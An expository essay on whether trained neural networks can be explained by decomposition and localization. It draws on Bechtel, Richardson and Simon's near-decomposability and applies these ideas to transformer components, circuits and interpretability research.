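# Decomposition, localization and near-decomposability in trained neural networks

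## What decomposing and localizing mean, and what a transformer is made of

A mechanistic explanation accounts for a system's behaviour by dividing the system into parts, finding out what each part does, and showing how the parts together produce the behaviour. Biologists explain the heart this way: the chambers contract, the valves keep blood from flowing back, and the timing of the contractions makes the heart work as a pump. Philosophers of science call the two main steps decomposition and localization. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability now apply the same steps to artificial neural networks, especially the large language models behind chatbots. It is an open question whether a trained network can be explained by its parts.

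The main reason for doubt is that nobody designed the parts. An engineer who takes apart a competitor's engine can assume that someone gave each piece a job. But a neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure sets those numbers in small steps that each slightly improve the output. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only this training process and almost never understand the mechanisms that result. They give the example of a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A person might do such sums by carrying digits, but anyone looking for a part of the network that does this would not have found one.

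Physiologists have explained a good deal about the liver by taking it apart, though nobody designed it, so the lack of a designer does not rule out explaining a trained network the same way.

### Decomposition and localization

The vocabulary of decomposition and localization comes from William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, two philosophers of science who studied how biologists and psychologists arrived at their explanations. *Discovering Complexity* (1993) describes decomposition as the attempt to distinguish a system's functional and structural components, and localization as the assignment of specific functions to specific structures.

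In the opening chapters, which begin with *Cognitive Strategies and Scientific Discovery*, they distinguish two ways to decompose a system. An investigator can physically isolate pieces and then ask what each one does, or can guess which operations the behaviour requires and then look for components that perform them. Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen later gave the two results their usual names in *Explanation*. In their usage, a functional decomposition divides the overall activity into operations, such as the chemical reactions that break down glucose in a cell, while a structural decomposition divides the system itself into parts, such as the cell's nucleus and mitochondria.

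A structural decomposition can be accurate but useless for explanation. Bechtel and Abrahamsen repeat the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that one could dice any system into cubes. The cubes would be real pieces of the system, but none would perform an operation that helps to explain anything. An explanation needs "working parts", and researchers show that something is a working part by linking it to an operation. Bechtel and Abrahamsen illustrate this with the history of the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells. For decades after its discovery in the nineteenth century, biologists suspected that it was an artefact of the stains they used, and George Palade argued as much in 1949. He later found that newly made proteins migrate to the Golgi region, where the cell concentrates them into packets for secretion. Identifying this operation ended serious doubts about the structure's existence.

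The philosopher Petri Ylikoski writes in *The heuristic of decomposition and localization* that localization does not require a component to occupy one continuous region or serve only one function, nor does it require processing to run in a straight line. A pattern across thousands of neurons could therefore count as a part. But localization does assume that an investigator can study the components separately and make sense of what they do. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon called systems that roughly meet this condition nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions inside their subsystems matter more than interactions between them.

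Bechtel and Richardson treat both steps as heuristics, shortcuts that make a search manageable by assuming something about the answer. Here the assumption is that a few functions produce the behaviour and interact little. An example they take from the geneticist Richard Lewontin shows roughly how much work this saves. In a population with ten genes that have two variants each, ten numbers are enough to describe the genetic state if the genes are inherited independently, but linked genes require 1,023 because the description has to cover combinations of variants.

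Such a shortcut fails systematically wherever its assumption is false, and an investigator usually cannot know in advance whether the assumption holds. Bechtel and Richardson say that one finds out afterwards, by seeing how closely one can approximate the system's behaviour while treating it as decomposable. They add that the failure of a decomposition is often more enlightening than its success, because it points to influences that the first account left out. Ylikoski's explanation is that a successful simple hypothesis identifies what produces an effect but leaves open how, whereas a failed one gives the investigator something definite to ask about. An elaborate hypothesis can fail in so many ways that it is hard to learn much from the failure.

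This could become an excuse for never giving up. Ylikoski concedes that after repeated failures, researchers should begin to doubt that the system is nearly decomposable, but does not say how many failures that would take.

### Broca, Wernicke and feedback

Explanations of this kind tend to grow more complicated in a particular order, which Bechtel (1997) illustrates in *Dynamics and Decomposition* with the study of language in the brain.

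It often begins with a simple, or direct, localization, which assigns a whole activity to a single part. In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca attributed articulate speech to an area in the frontal cortex. His evidence came from a patient whose only utterance was the syllable "tan". But Hagoort (2006) describes the patient's brain damage as extensive, including frontal, parietal and temporal cortex of the left hemisphere. Broca used the degree of tissue death and the patient's medical history to infer that the frontal damage was responsible for the loss of speech.

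A complex localization assigns different operations of one activity to several parts that work in sequence. Carl Wernicke moved to this kind of account in 1874, when he assigned different language tasks to different brain areas. According to *Cognitive neuroscience of language*, the model that grew out of this work placed speech production in Broca's area and comprehension in Wernicke's area, with a bundle of fibres connecting them.

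Researchers then often discover feedback. Bechtel and Richardson call a system integrated when its parts have distinct operations but modulate one another. For language, Bechtel cites the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who drew on experiments in which electrical stimulation disturbed speech. Stimulation close to the motor cortex interfered with speech movements, while stimulation farther away affected syntax and meaning. Deacon proposed that areas affecting the same activity are linked in loops, settle into a joint state, and pass information towards the areas that control movement.

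Tremblay and Dick (2016) argue that the two-centre model is no longer adequate, partly because it relies on outdated brain anatomy, and *Cognitive neuroscience of language* calls it "largely obsolete". On Bechtel's reading, though, revisions to the model left intact the idea that different brain areas do different work.

How far an integrated system divides into parts is less clear than the definition suggests. In the 1993 book, the organization of such a system helps determine what each part does, and the system is only minimally decomposable. In Bechtel's more optimistic 1997 paper, the components keep a "first-order independence", so one can say what each does even though others modulate it. His example is the macaque visual system, which has 32 regions and roughly 300 sets of connections, about a third of those possible. Researchers nonetheless assign colour, shape and motion to different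 regions. If other parts only turn a component's activity up or down, knowing its function is very useful. But a label that was correct in one experiment may be wrong in the next if the other parts change the function itself.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The sizes below are for GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied heavily because it is small.

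A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

A network's weights are the numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. GPT-2 small has about 124 million of them. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular text, so they change with the input. Researchers have looked for parts among both weights and activations.

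Each token starts out as a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position. This vector then passes through 24 layers, and each layer adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + layer output

The running vector is called the residual stream. Writing x₀ for the starting vector and f₁, f₂ and so on for what the layers compute, the vector after n layers is

xₙ = x₀ + f₁(x₀) + f₂(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ₋₁)

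A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. (The formula leaves out some rescaling and the fact that half of the layers also use the vectors of earlier tokens.) Although the final vector is a sum with one term per layer, the terms depend on each other, which makes the network harder to decompose than the formula suggests. The input to every layer is the total of everything before it, so changing f₁ generally changes all the later terms too.

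The layers alternate between two types. An attention layer moves information between tokens, and it consists of attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, that operate side by side. For a given token, a head does the following:

- It computes a score for that token and for each earlier one, based on how well a "query" vector from the current token matches a "key" vector from the other.
- It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one.
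- It takes the average, with those weights, of further vectors computed from the tokens, and adds a transformed version of this average to the current token's residual stream.

In a sentence about Mary, an attention head processing a later "she" might put most of its weight on "Mary", and so carry information about Mary to the position of "she".

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function that pushes most negative values close to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to 768 numbers. Each of the 3,072 intermediate units is a neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies the nonlinear function to it. The whole model has 144 attention heads and 36,864 neurons.

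While a transformer processes a text, its later layers can affect its earlier ones only through the words it has already produced, which it reads as input. If a transformer is an integrated system, its parts must modulate one another without the kind of feedback that Deacon proposed for the brain.

The architecture divides a network into neurons, heads and layers, but these units may be no better than Craver's cubes. Sharkey and colleagues split reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network, describing what the components do, and testing the descriptions. They think the obvious units cause problems at the first step. Single neurons and attention heads often respond to several different kinds of input. Layers appear too coarse, and some representations may span more than one. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, agrees that neurons are often poor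 units of explanation but maintains that the relevant components can in principle be identified. He looks for them in features, which are properties of the data that the network represents, and in circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers say carries out a particular task.

Researchers commonly test such a claim by ablation, which means removing a part's contribution, or replacing it with another value, and measuring what changes. Ablation is easy in a transformer, where one can leave a term out of the sum, but the results are harder to interpret. Physiologists relied on ablation in the nineteenth century. Bechtel and Richardson repeat the psychologist Richard Gregory's caution that a radio may hum after someone removes a resistor, but that does not make the resistor a hum suppressor.

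### Three positions

Some researchers hold that trained networks have separable parts, each with a function that can be identified on its own and that stays the same wherever the part is active. Rabiza's argument leans this way. Others hold that networks cannot be usefully divided into parts, because the behaviour depends on so many interactions that assigning functions to components explains little. The same dispute exists about brains. Silberstein and Chemero argue in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences* that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both decomposition and localization. A middle position is that networks have parts with distinct operations, but each part's contribution depends on the input and on the rest of the network.

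The disagreement comes down to a number of narrower questions, and someone could side with one camp on some of them and with another on the rest:

- Does ordinary training tend to produce modules?
- If a network represents more features than it has neurons, which is known as superposition, can researchers still separate them?
- Are the parts neurons, directions or larger subspaces in the space of activations, or components of the weights?
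- Do the effects of the parts add up, or does the effect of one depend on what the others are doing?
- What does an ablation reveal if other parts compensate for the loss?
- Are the layers successive stages of processing?
- Can developers train networks to be decomposable, and how much performance would they give up?

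## Simon's near-decomposability and how it carries over to a network

Whether a network divides into modules depends on what counts as weak interaction between its parts. The usual starting point is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), which loosely describes a complex system as one with many parts that interact in a nonsimple way. Simon thought the whole was more than the sum of its parts in a practical rather than a metaphysical sense, because someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction may still find it hard to work out what the whole will do. Trained networks are an extreme case, since developers can read off every weight and compute every activation without understanding the result.

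Simon argued that complex systems in nature tend to be hierarchic, made of subsystems that are themselves made of smaller subsystems, and that such hierarchies are generally nearly decomposable.

### The watchmakers

Simon argues for hierarchy with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of about 1,000 parts while customers keep phoning them. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of those into a watch. When he answers a call, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

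Suppose a call comes with probability p = 0.01 each time either man adds a part. Tempus needs 1,000 additions in a row without a call, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 44 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but each needs only ten uninterrupted additions, so he succeeds nine times out of ten. Simon roughly estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long. The ratio is closer to 2,000, because the expected number of additions needed to get n in a row is ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1)/p, which gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora's 111 assemblies combined. If each part takes a minute, as in the retelling in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), Hora needs about 20 hours and Tempus more than four years.

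Simon concluded that complex forms evolve much faster if there are stable intermediate forms, so the complex systems in nature will mostly be hierarchies, though he did not take the numbers seriously as biology. In a 1996 version of the argument, he added that a component's contribution to fitness in a nearly decomposable organism does not depend on the detailed structure of the other components, so natural selection could improve the eye without requiring changes to the liver.

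### Heat flow in a building

Simon explained near-decomposability with the example of a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate poorly. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, each room will be at nearly one temperature after a few hours, but the rooms will still differ from each other. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly one temperature.

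The rates at which heat flows between cubicles form a matrix. If one lists cubicles in the same room next to each other, the large entries lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and all the entries outside the blocks are smaller than some small number ε. Simon called a matrix like this nearly decomposable, and stated two propositions about the systems it describes:

- In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others.
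- In the long run, each subsystem depends "in only an aggregate way" on the others.

Two rooms with two cubicles each are enough to see how this works. Call the temperatures a₁ and a₂ in room A, and b₁ and b₂ in room B. Let the exchange rate be 1 per hour inside a room and 0.01 between every pair of cubicles in different rooms. Then the first cubicle follows

da₁/dt = (a₂ − a₁) + 0.01(b₁ − a₁) + 0.01(b₂ − a₁)

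and the matrix for all four is

| | a₁ | a₂ | b₁ | b₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | −1.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| a₂ | 1 | −1.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| b₁ | 0.01 | 0.01 | −1.02 | 1 |
| b₂ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | −1.02 |

Subtracting the equation for a₂ from the one for a₁ shows that a₁ − a₂ decays at rate 2.02, and b₁ − b₂ decays at the same rate. The difference between the two room averages decays at rate 0.04. The average temperature of the whole building stays constant (rate 0) because no heat escapes. Temperatures therefore even out about fifty times faster within each room than between the rooms.

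Suppose the cubicles start at 30 and 20 degrees in room A, and at 14 and 6 degrees in room B. After two hours, cubicles in the same room differ by less than 0.2 degrees, while the room averages are still 13.8 degrees apart. After 100 hours the averages are 0.3 degrees apart. If room B had started 20 degrees hotter, the average of room A after two hours would be less than 0.8 degrees higher, which is the short-run independence. As for the long run, the average A of the first room follows dA/dt = 0.02(B − A), where B is the average of the second, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict it. (Here the average is all that ever matters, because every pair of cubicles across the wall exchanges heat at the same rate. If only one pair did, the average would be enough only once the rooms had evened out.)

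Ando and Simon (1961) proved the general result behind this in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. They showed that one can represent a nearly decomposable system as a set of independent subsystems plus an aggregate system with one variable for each subsystem. Their result concerns the limit in which the entries outside the blocks approach zero. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, worked out how accurate the approximation is for random processes when those entries are merely small. The accuracy depends on both the strongest coupling between subsystems and how strongly each subsystem is connected internally. For example, if a partition inside a room insulated nearly as well as the room's outer walls, one thermometer would not be enough for the room, however thick those walls were.

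Near-decomposability is a matter of degree. Simon thought that very few conceivable systems have the property, and that the number depends on how small ε must be. In chemistry, bond strengths suggest a threshold. Typical covalent bonds have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole and hydrogen bonds about 10, so an ε just below the strength of a covalent bond divides matter into molecules. Where strengths vary smoothly, the investigator has to pick a threshold, and different choices will give different parts.

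### The same building in other variables

The blocks in the matrix also depend on which variables one writes down. Keep a₁ and b₁ from the example, but replace the other two temperatures with s = (a₂ + b₂)/√2 and t = (a₂ − b₂)/√2. This is a rotation, so it loses no information, and anyone can recover the four temperatures from the new numbers. The matrix becomes

| | a₁ | b₁ | s | t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
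| a₁ | −1.02 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| b₁ | 0.01 | −1.02 | 0.71 | −0.70 |
| s | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.01 | 0 |
| t | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | −1.03 |

The building is the same and the decay rates are still 0, 0.04, 2.02 and 2.02. But every variable now has two links of strength 0.7. Any division of the four variables into groups leaves some of these strong links between groups, so someone who had only these variables would not see the rooms.

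All the off-diagonal entries become zero if the variables are the building average, the difference between the two room averages, and the difference between the two cubicles in each room. Every symmetric matrix has such a set of variables, so it is uninformative to say that a linear system with a symmetric matrix decomposes in some set of variables. The cubicle temperatures were a sensible choice for reasons outside the matrix, since the walls are real and someone can put a heater in a single cubicle.

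In a transformer, the MLP layers single out the neurons as a set of variables, because they apply their nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The residual stream mostly doesn't single out its coordinates, because one could rotate it and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and the model would produce the same outputs, apart from details of the rescaling. So the absence of groups among the 768 coordinates of the residual stream in GPT-2 small is not much evidence against modules.

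Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, found a clear case of hidden groups in small recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each time step. They looked for two groups of variables where removing each group impairs a different task and spares the other. In networks with a smooth, saturating nonlinear function, the best grouping of neurons they found scored only 0.08 on their index of this double dissociation. The score rose to 0.37 when they allowed a rotation first, and to 0.47 with a more general linear map. In networks with a different nonlinear function, grouping single neurons scored 0.59 without either transformation. These figures are for one pair of tasks with no computational requirements in common, which is a favourable case.

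Saha and colleagues report a similar pattern for grammar and meaning in language models, but their evidence is weaker. They checked whether sentences with the same grammar, or the same meaning, lay close together in the subspace they had found for that property. They did not test whether the model kept one ability after the subspace for the other was removed. A search with more freedom to choose its variables also finds separations more easily, although they say their control experiments rule this out as the explanation.

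*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) takes a more direct approach and searches for variables that interact sparsely. In two small networks, one for modular addition and one for classifying images, it found variables that interacted more sparsely and were easier to interpret than the directions of greatest variation in the activations. In language models, the interactions were sparser only in some layers, and the variables were no easier to interpret. Parts that interact weakly may therefore still be hard for a person to understand.

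### Two of Simon's qualifications

Simon thought that most economies are nearly decomposable, since the price of a good depends mainly on the prices of a few other goods and on some overall averages. But he said the definition needs a slight modification to accommodate consumption, which is strongly linked to most other sectors. The residual stream is an obvious counterpart in a transformer, since every layer reads from it and adds to it. The remaining parts can still form modules, but a hub of this kind gives each of them a short route to all the others.

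Simon's other, more worrying qualification is that important complex systems without a hierarchy, if there are any, may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because following all their interactions would exceed our memory and computing power. He did not try to settle whether we understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because we fail to notice the rest. But he thought the evolutionary argument made the first explanation at least half the truth.

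This creates a selection effect in research on networks. Researchers will publish explanations of the behaviours that depend on a few weakly interacting parts, whether such behaviours are typical or rare. A list of successes is therefore weak evidence that networks are nearly decomposable in general. Researchers would learn more by choosing the behaviours in advance and reporting how many attempts to explain them failed.

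### What could replace heat flow

Both of Simon's propositions describe behavior over time, and a transformer computing its next token has no comparable time dimension because it runs each layer only once. One could treat depth as time, but the layers have different weights, so no single matrix is applied repeatedly. GPT-2 small would also have only 24 steps in which to settle. The idea that could carry over is that each part works independently of the details of the others and depends on them only through a few summary quantities. Testing this requires a measure of interaction to put in the matrix, and there are at least four candidates.

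The simplest measure of interaction between two parts of a network is the strength of the weights that connect them. Weights are easy to read, but unlike heat-flow rates they have no common unit. If a network's nonlinear function sets negative values to zero, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing the network's output. A few connections can also carry a lot of information. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built recurrent networks from two modules of 25 neurons and showed each module a different handwritten digit. The task required each module to recognize its own digit, and also depended on whether the two digits were both odd or both even. In principle, the modules needed to share only one bit. But with about a tenth of the possible connections between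 them, the modules were still only weakly specialized. Specialization rose sharply only when Béna and Goodman removed nearly all of the remaining connections.

A second candidate is the causal effect of changing one part's activation on another part or on the output. This seems closest to Simon's matrix, whose entries determine how warming one cubicle affects another. One version uses the second derivative of the network's error with respect to the activations of two units, which is zero if the effect of slightly changing one unit does not depend on the other. But the effect depends on the input and on the size of the change, so a network has a different matrix for each text.

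Co-activation, the third candidate, measures whether two parts tend to be active on the same inputs. Neuroscientists rely on it heavily because recording from a brain is much easier than intervening on it. But two parts can be active together without interacting, just as two south-facing rooms warm up together on a sunny day even if no heat passes between them.

The last candidate is change during training, where there is a real clock. Training usually works by gradient descent, which computes how a small change in each weight would affect the error and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Let w be the list of weights and w\* their values at a minimum of the error. Near that minimum, with small steps,

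d(w − w\*)/dt = −H(w − w\*)

where H contains the second derivatives of the error with respect to each pair of weights. This has the same form as the heat equations. If H has large entries only in blocks, each block of weights will at first settle almost independently of the others. In practice, developers use more elaborate update rules and often stop training large models well before a minimum. Coupling of this kind also concerns how a network learns, and two parts that never affect each other's activations can still be coupled in training because both adjust to the same remaining error.

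These measures may pick out different parts. Suppose two neurons both respond to French text, but one raises the scores of French words and the other raises the scores of French quotation marks. Grouping neurons by co-activation puts these two in the same module, while grouping them by their effects on the output separates them. There may also be no weight connecting them.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found this kind of disagreement in practice. They grouped the units of 249 small digit-recognition networks using eight similarity measures, half based on how units respond to inputs (co-activation is one of these) and half on how units affect the output or the error. They had expected all eight to be roughly consistent, but the groupings mostly agreed within each half and had little in common across the halves. Some of the grouping by effects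 was already present in untrained networks, so finding such groups does not by itself show that a network has learned a division of labour. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution, in which case there were no real modules for the measures to agree on.

Different measures of modularity sometimes agree. Béna and Goodman used three measures, based on ablation, correlations and what a second network could decode from each module, and all three followed similar trends. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) describes a recurrent network whose training objective pushed two groups of neurons to share little information. The groups were visible in the correlations between neurons. Their connections to the outputs were also more separate than in networks trained without this objective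 (0.173 against 0.021 on an index of separation), though the result varied a lot. This suggests that the measures can agree if training favours it, but a claim that a network is modular is hard to assess without knowing which measure was used.

### Gradient descent is not a watchmaker

Simon's parable of the watchmakers Hora and Tempus does not give a general reason to expect trained networks to be nearly decomposable, because training works differently. Tempus is slow because he loses his unfinished work when interrupted, but a network is complete at every step of gradient descent and keeps its weights if training stops. Training also adjusts all the weights at once rather than assembling finished parts in sequence.

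Another example in Simon's paper is closer to training. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. Gradient descent gets something like a click for every weight at every step. But the correct setting of one dial does not depend on the other dials, whereas the best value for a weight usually depends on the other weights. Gradient descent handles this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one, so it can make coordinated changes across an entangled network. Random mutation cannot do this, which is why the independence of components matters more to Simon's evolutionary argument than it does to training.

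The parable has faced a similar objection in biology, because evolution does not assemble organisms part by part either. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, reply that this objection misses Simon's point that modular systems are more stable under random disturbances. Some training includes such disturbances through dropout, a method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. But Lange and colleagues found that dropout made units in their networks near-copies of one another, which protects against damage without dividing up the work.

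A weaker form of Simon's argument might still hold. If a modular solution takes fewer steps to reach from random starting weights than an entangled one, training will tend to find it first. The parable gives no reason to think the modular solution takes fewer steps, so that reason would have to come from elsewhere. Biologists have proposed several other causes of modularity, and *Resolving Anomalies in the Behaviour of a Modularity Inducing Problem Domain* (2021) lists three: goals that vary in a modular way, pressure towards parsimony, and specialization. At least the first two have rough counterparts in language model training, which uses a wide mixture of texts and often penalizes large weights.

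## The case that trained networks have separable parts

Researchers who think trained networks have separable parts often start from how biologists work, and rarely rely on Simon's evolutionary argument. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that once AI systems become complex enough, people should investigate them "through the same lens as biological organisms" rather than as technical artefacts.

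Kästner and Crook contrast this with the usual way of explaining AI systems, which applies a separate tool to each question. LIME, for example, highlights the features of an input that mattered most for one classification. They think such tools are useful, but that combining their outputs, however many there are, would not show how a system works as a whole. Their example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Highlighting the label shows that it mattered, but not why. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made it easy to explain the mistake and to predict how the model would handle other written labels.

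Kästner and Crook recommend decomposition and localization, followed by recomposition, which means building the system back up from what one has learned about its parts. Rabiza adopts the same three steps and answers the objection that networks may not be mechanisms, since most exist only as matrix arithmetic on ordinary chips, with no physical component for each neuron. Rabiza replies that a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes on it, is also purely mathematical, yet we can explain its computations by what the tape and the device do. This seems right, but it shows only that networks can have working parts, not that those parts interact weakly enough to study separately.

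Another objection is that neuroscientists have used these methods for decades without explaining the brain. Kästner and Crook answer that people who study networks know every weight, can run any experiment they can think of, and can choose to build models that are easier to study. The first two advantages would make any parts easier to find, but would not make a network less entangled.

### Curve detectors

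The best-known early statement of this position comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, meaning weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can rigorously study and understand.
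- Similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

Their main example was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Each neuron seemed to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. Images optimized to activate these neurons contained curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. Artificial curves also activated each neuron, but only near its expected orientation. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started.

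The weights fitted this account. A curve detector has positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors of similar orientation and negative weights from those of the opposite orientation. The positive weights are arranged along a curve. The detector's output goes to neurons that detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues also set the weights of a replacement circuit by hand, following their own description of the algorithm, and found that it "significantly" mimicked the original.

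This last step is a recomposition, and it is a demanding test because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably have produced a detector that did not work. It shows that the algorithm Olah and colleagues described is enough to detect curves, but not that the trained network does nothing else with the same neurons. They say they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, and could not rule out rare cases in which the neurons respond to something other than curves.

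They also describe a more complex circuit, which detects dog heads. Over three layers, it processes left-facing and right-facing heads in two mirrored pathways, then combines them in neurons that respond to either. The pathways have distinct functions, but each inhibits the other. In Bechtel and Richardson's terms, the circuit looks more like an integrated system than a set of independent parts, even though the example comes from one of the strongest arguments for separable parts.

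### Given parts and discovered parts

One version of this position is that a network's parts are the units of its architecture, such as neurons. It resembles the neuron doctrine in neuroscience, the idea that individual neurons are the structural and functional units of the nervous system. Olah and colleagues leaned this way in 2020. They wrote that thousands of hours of studying neurons had convinced them that neurons are typically understandable, though sometimes other directions in activation space are the better unit.

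They also described the main problem with it, which is that a neuron can respond to things with no obvious feature in common. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

Most supporters now hold that researchers have to discover the parts, because of the problems that Sharkey and colleagues see with treating neurons, attention heads and layers as the parts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) looks for components of the weights instead, and finds that those in attention layers typically span several heads. The older view, that the parts are the units built into the architecture, does better in networks trained to have few nonzero weights. *Individual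 Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) found that in one such transformer, only 12 to 31% of individual weights had a single short description of what they were used for.

The claim that the parts are there to be discovered is harder to refute. If someone shows that neurons are poor units, a supporter can say that the real parts are directions, and if directions fail, there are other candidates. There may also be no single correct set to find. Bushnaq and colleagues remark in a footnote that one would first have to accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist at all in non-toy networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption of one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which division is the real one, and Williams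 and colleagues think researchers should judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

Someone who thinks trained networks have separable parts can accept this, but their claim then changes from "this network has separable parts" to "this network can be divided in a way that works well for a given purpose". A division that is good enough for steering a model's tone might be useless for predicting what the model will do on unfamiliar inputs.

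### What reverse engineering takes for granted

Povich and Craver write that the assumption of near-decomposability "underlies the strategy of reverse engineering". So the fact that many researchers are looking for circuits is no evidence that networks are made of them. The evidence has to come from results that would be surprising if the network were entangled.

The assumption could easily be false. Povich and Craver mention regular networks of simple nodes, which have no nearly decomposable structure between the individual nodes and the behaviour of the whole. If a language model were like this, any circuit that someone identified at a level between its neurons and its behaviour would be arbitrary.

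Supporters therefore need reasons that do not already assume the answer. Three arguments recur in their writing, though they seldom spell out the premises.

### Structure in the world

The first argument says that a network has parts because the world does:

1. Training data has structure, because it comes from a world that has structure.
2. A network generalizes to new data only to the extent that it learns this structure.
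3. The structure consists largely of separable pieces, and a network that learns it will represent and process those pieces separately.
4. So a network that generalizes well has separable parts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend something close to the first two premises. They define structure as compressibility, so observations have structure if describing the process that generated them takes fewer bits than recording the observations themselves. For example, a pendulum's positions over time have structure because an equation and the starting conditions are enough to calculate every later position.

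Given this definition, the second premise is close to a definition of generalizing. The third premise is empirical and does not follow from the other two. The pendulum is highly compressible, but it has no separable parts, because its position and speed each constantly determine how the other changes. A network may also divide a problem differently than we would, as the one that learned modular addition did.

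The best evidence for the third premise would be very different networks developing the same parts. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image networks with different designs, and saw some simple features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. They called this evidence anecdotal. All four networks were also convolutional (they slide small filters across the image), which may explain some of the similarity.

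Kästner and Crook add a theoretical reason to expect convergence, the "contravariance principle" of Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. It implies that systems which perform complex tasks efficiently will tend to have similar functional organization. Findings about one language model might then carry over to another. But networks could also converge on the same entangled solution.

Regularities across networks don't have to take the form of parts. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026; Jamie Simon, not Herbert Simon) count representations shared across models as evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. They expect it to mainly describe coarse aggregate statistics, much as physics can predict the pressure of a gas without dividing the gas into modules. They don't see this theory as a rival to mechanistic interpretability,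 which they compare to biology, but it allows someone to accept the first two premises and remain neutral on the third.

If all three premises held, they would establish parts only for behaviour that generalizes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that a network may also memorize answers or rely on collections of faulty heuristics. The premises also would not establish that humans can understand the parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separately conjecture, in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that humans can understand the algorithms that generalizing networks learn. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without this principle, but researchers' need for it is not a reason to believe it.

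### Sparse use

Another argument starts from what a network does on a single input:

1. On any one input, a network makes significant use of only some of its mechanisms.
2. The same mechanisms recur on other inputs, in different combinations.
3. So the network has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs.

Some weights can go unused on a given input. In many networks, the nonlinear function sets negative values to zero, so if a neuron's weighted sum is negative, its outgoing weights contribute nothing. Weights can also go unused when they act on a direction in which the current activations have no component. For instance, the weights (0, 0, 2) applied to the activations (3, 1, 0) give 0 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0. In either case, deleting the unused weights for that input would not change the output.

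Bushnaq and colleagues "take for granted" that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. They say that otherwise nobody could decompose networks into separable functional units. That second claim is probably too strong, since all the chambers and valves of the heart work on every beat and physiologists can still tell what each one does. But sparse use does make parts much easier to find, because researchers can compare inputs that activate a part with inputs that don't.

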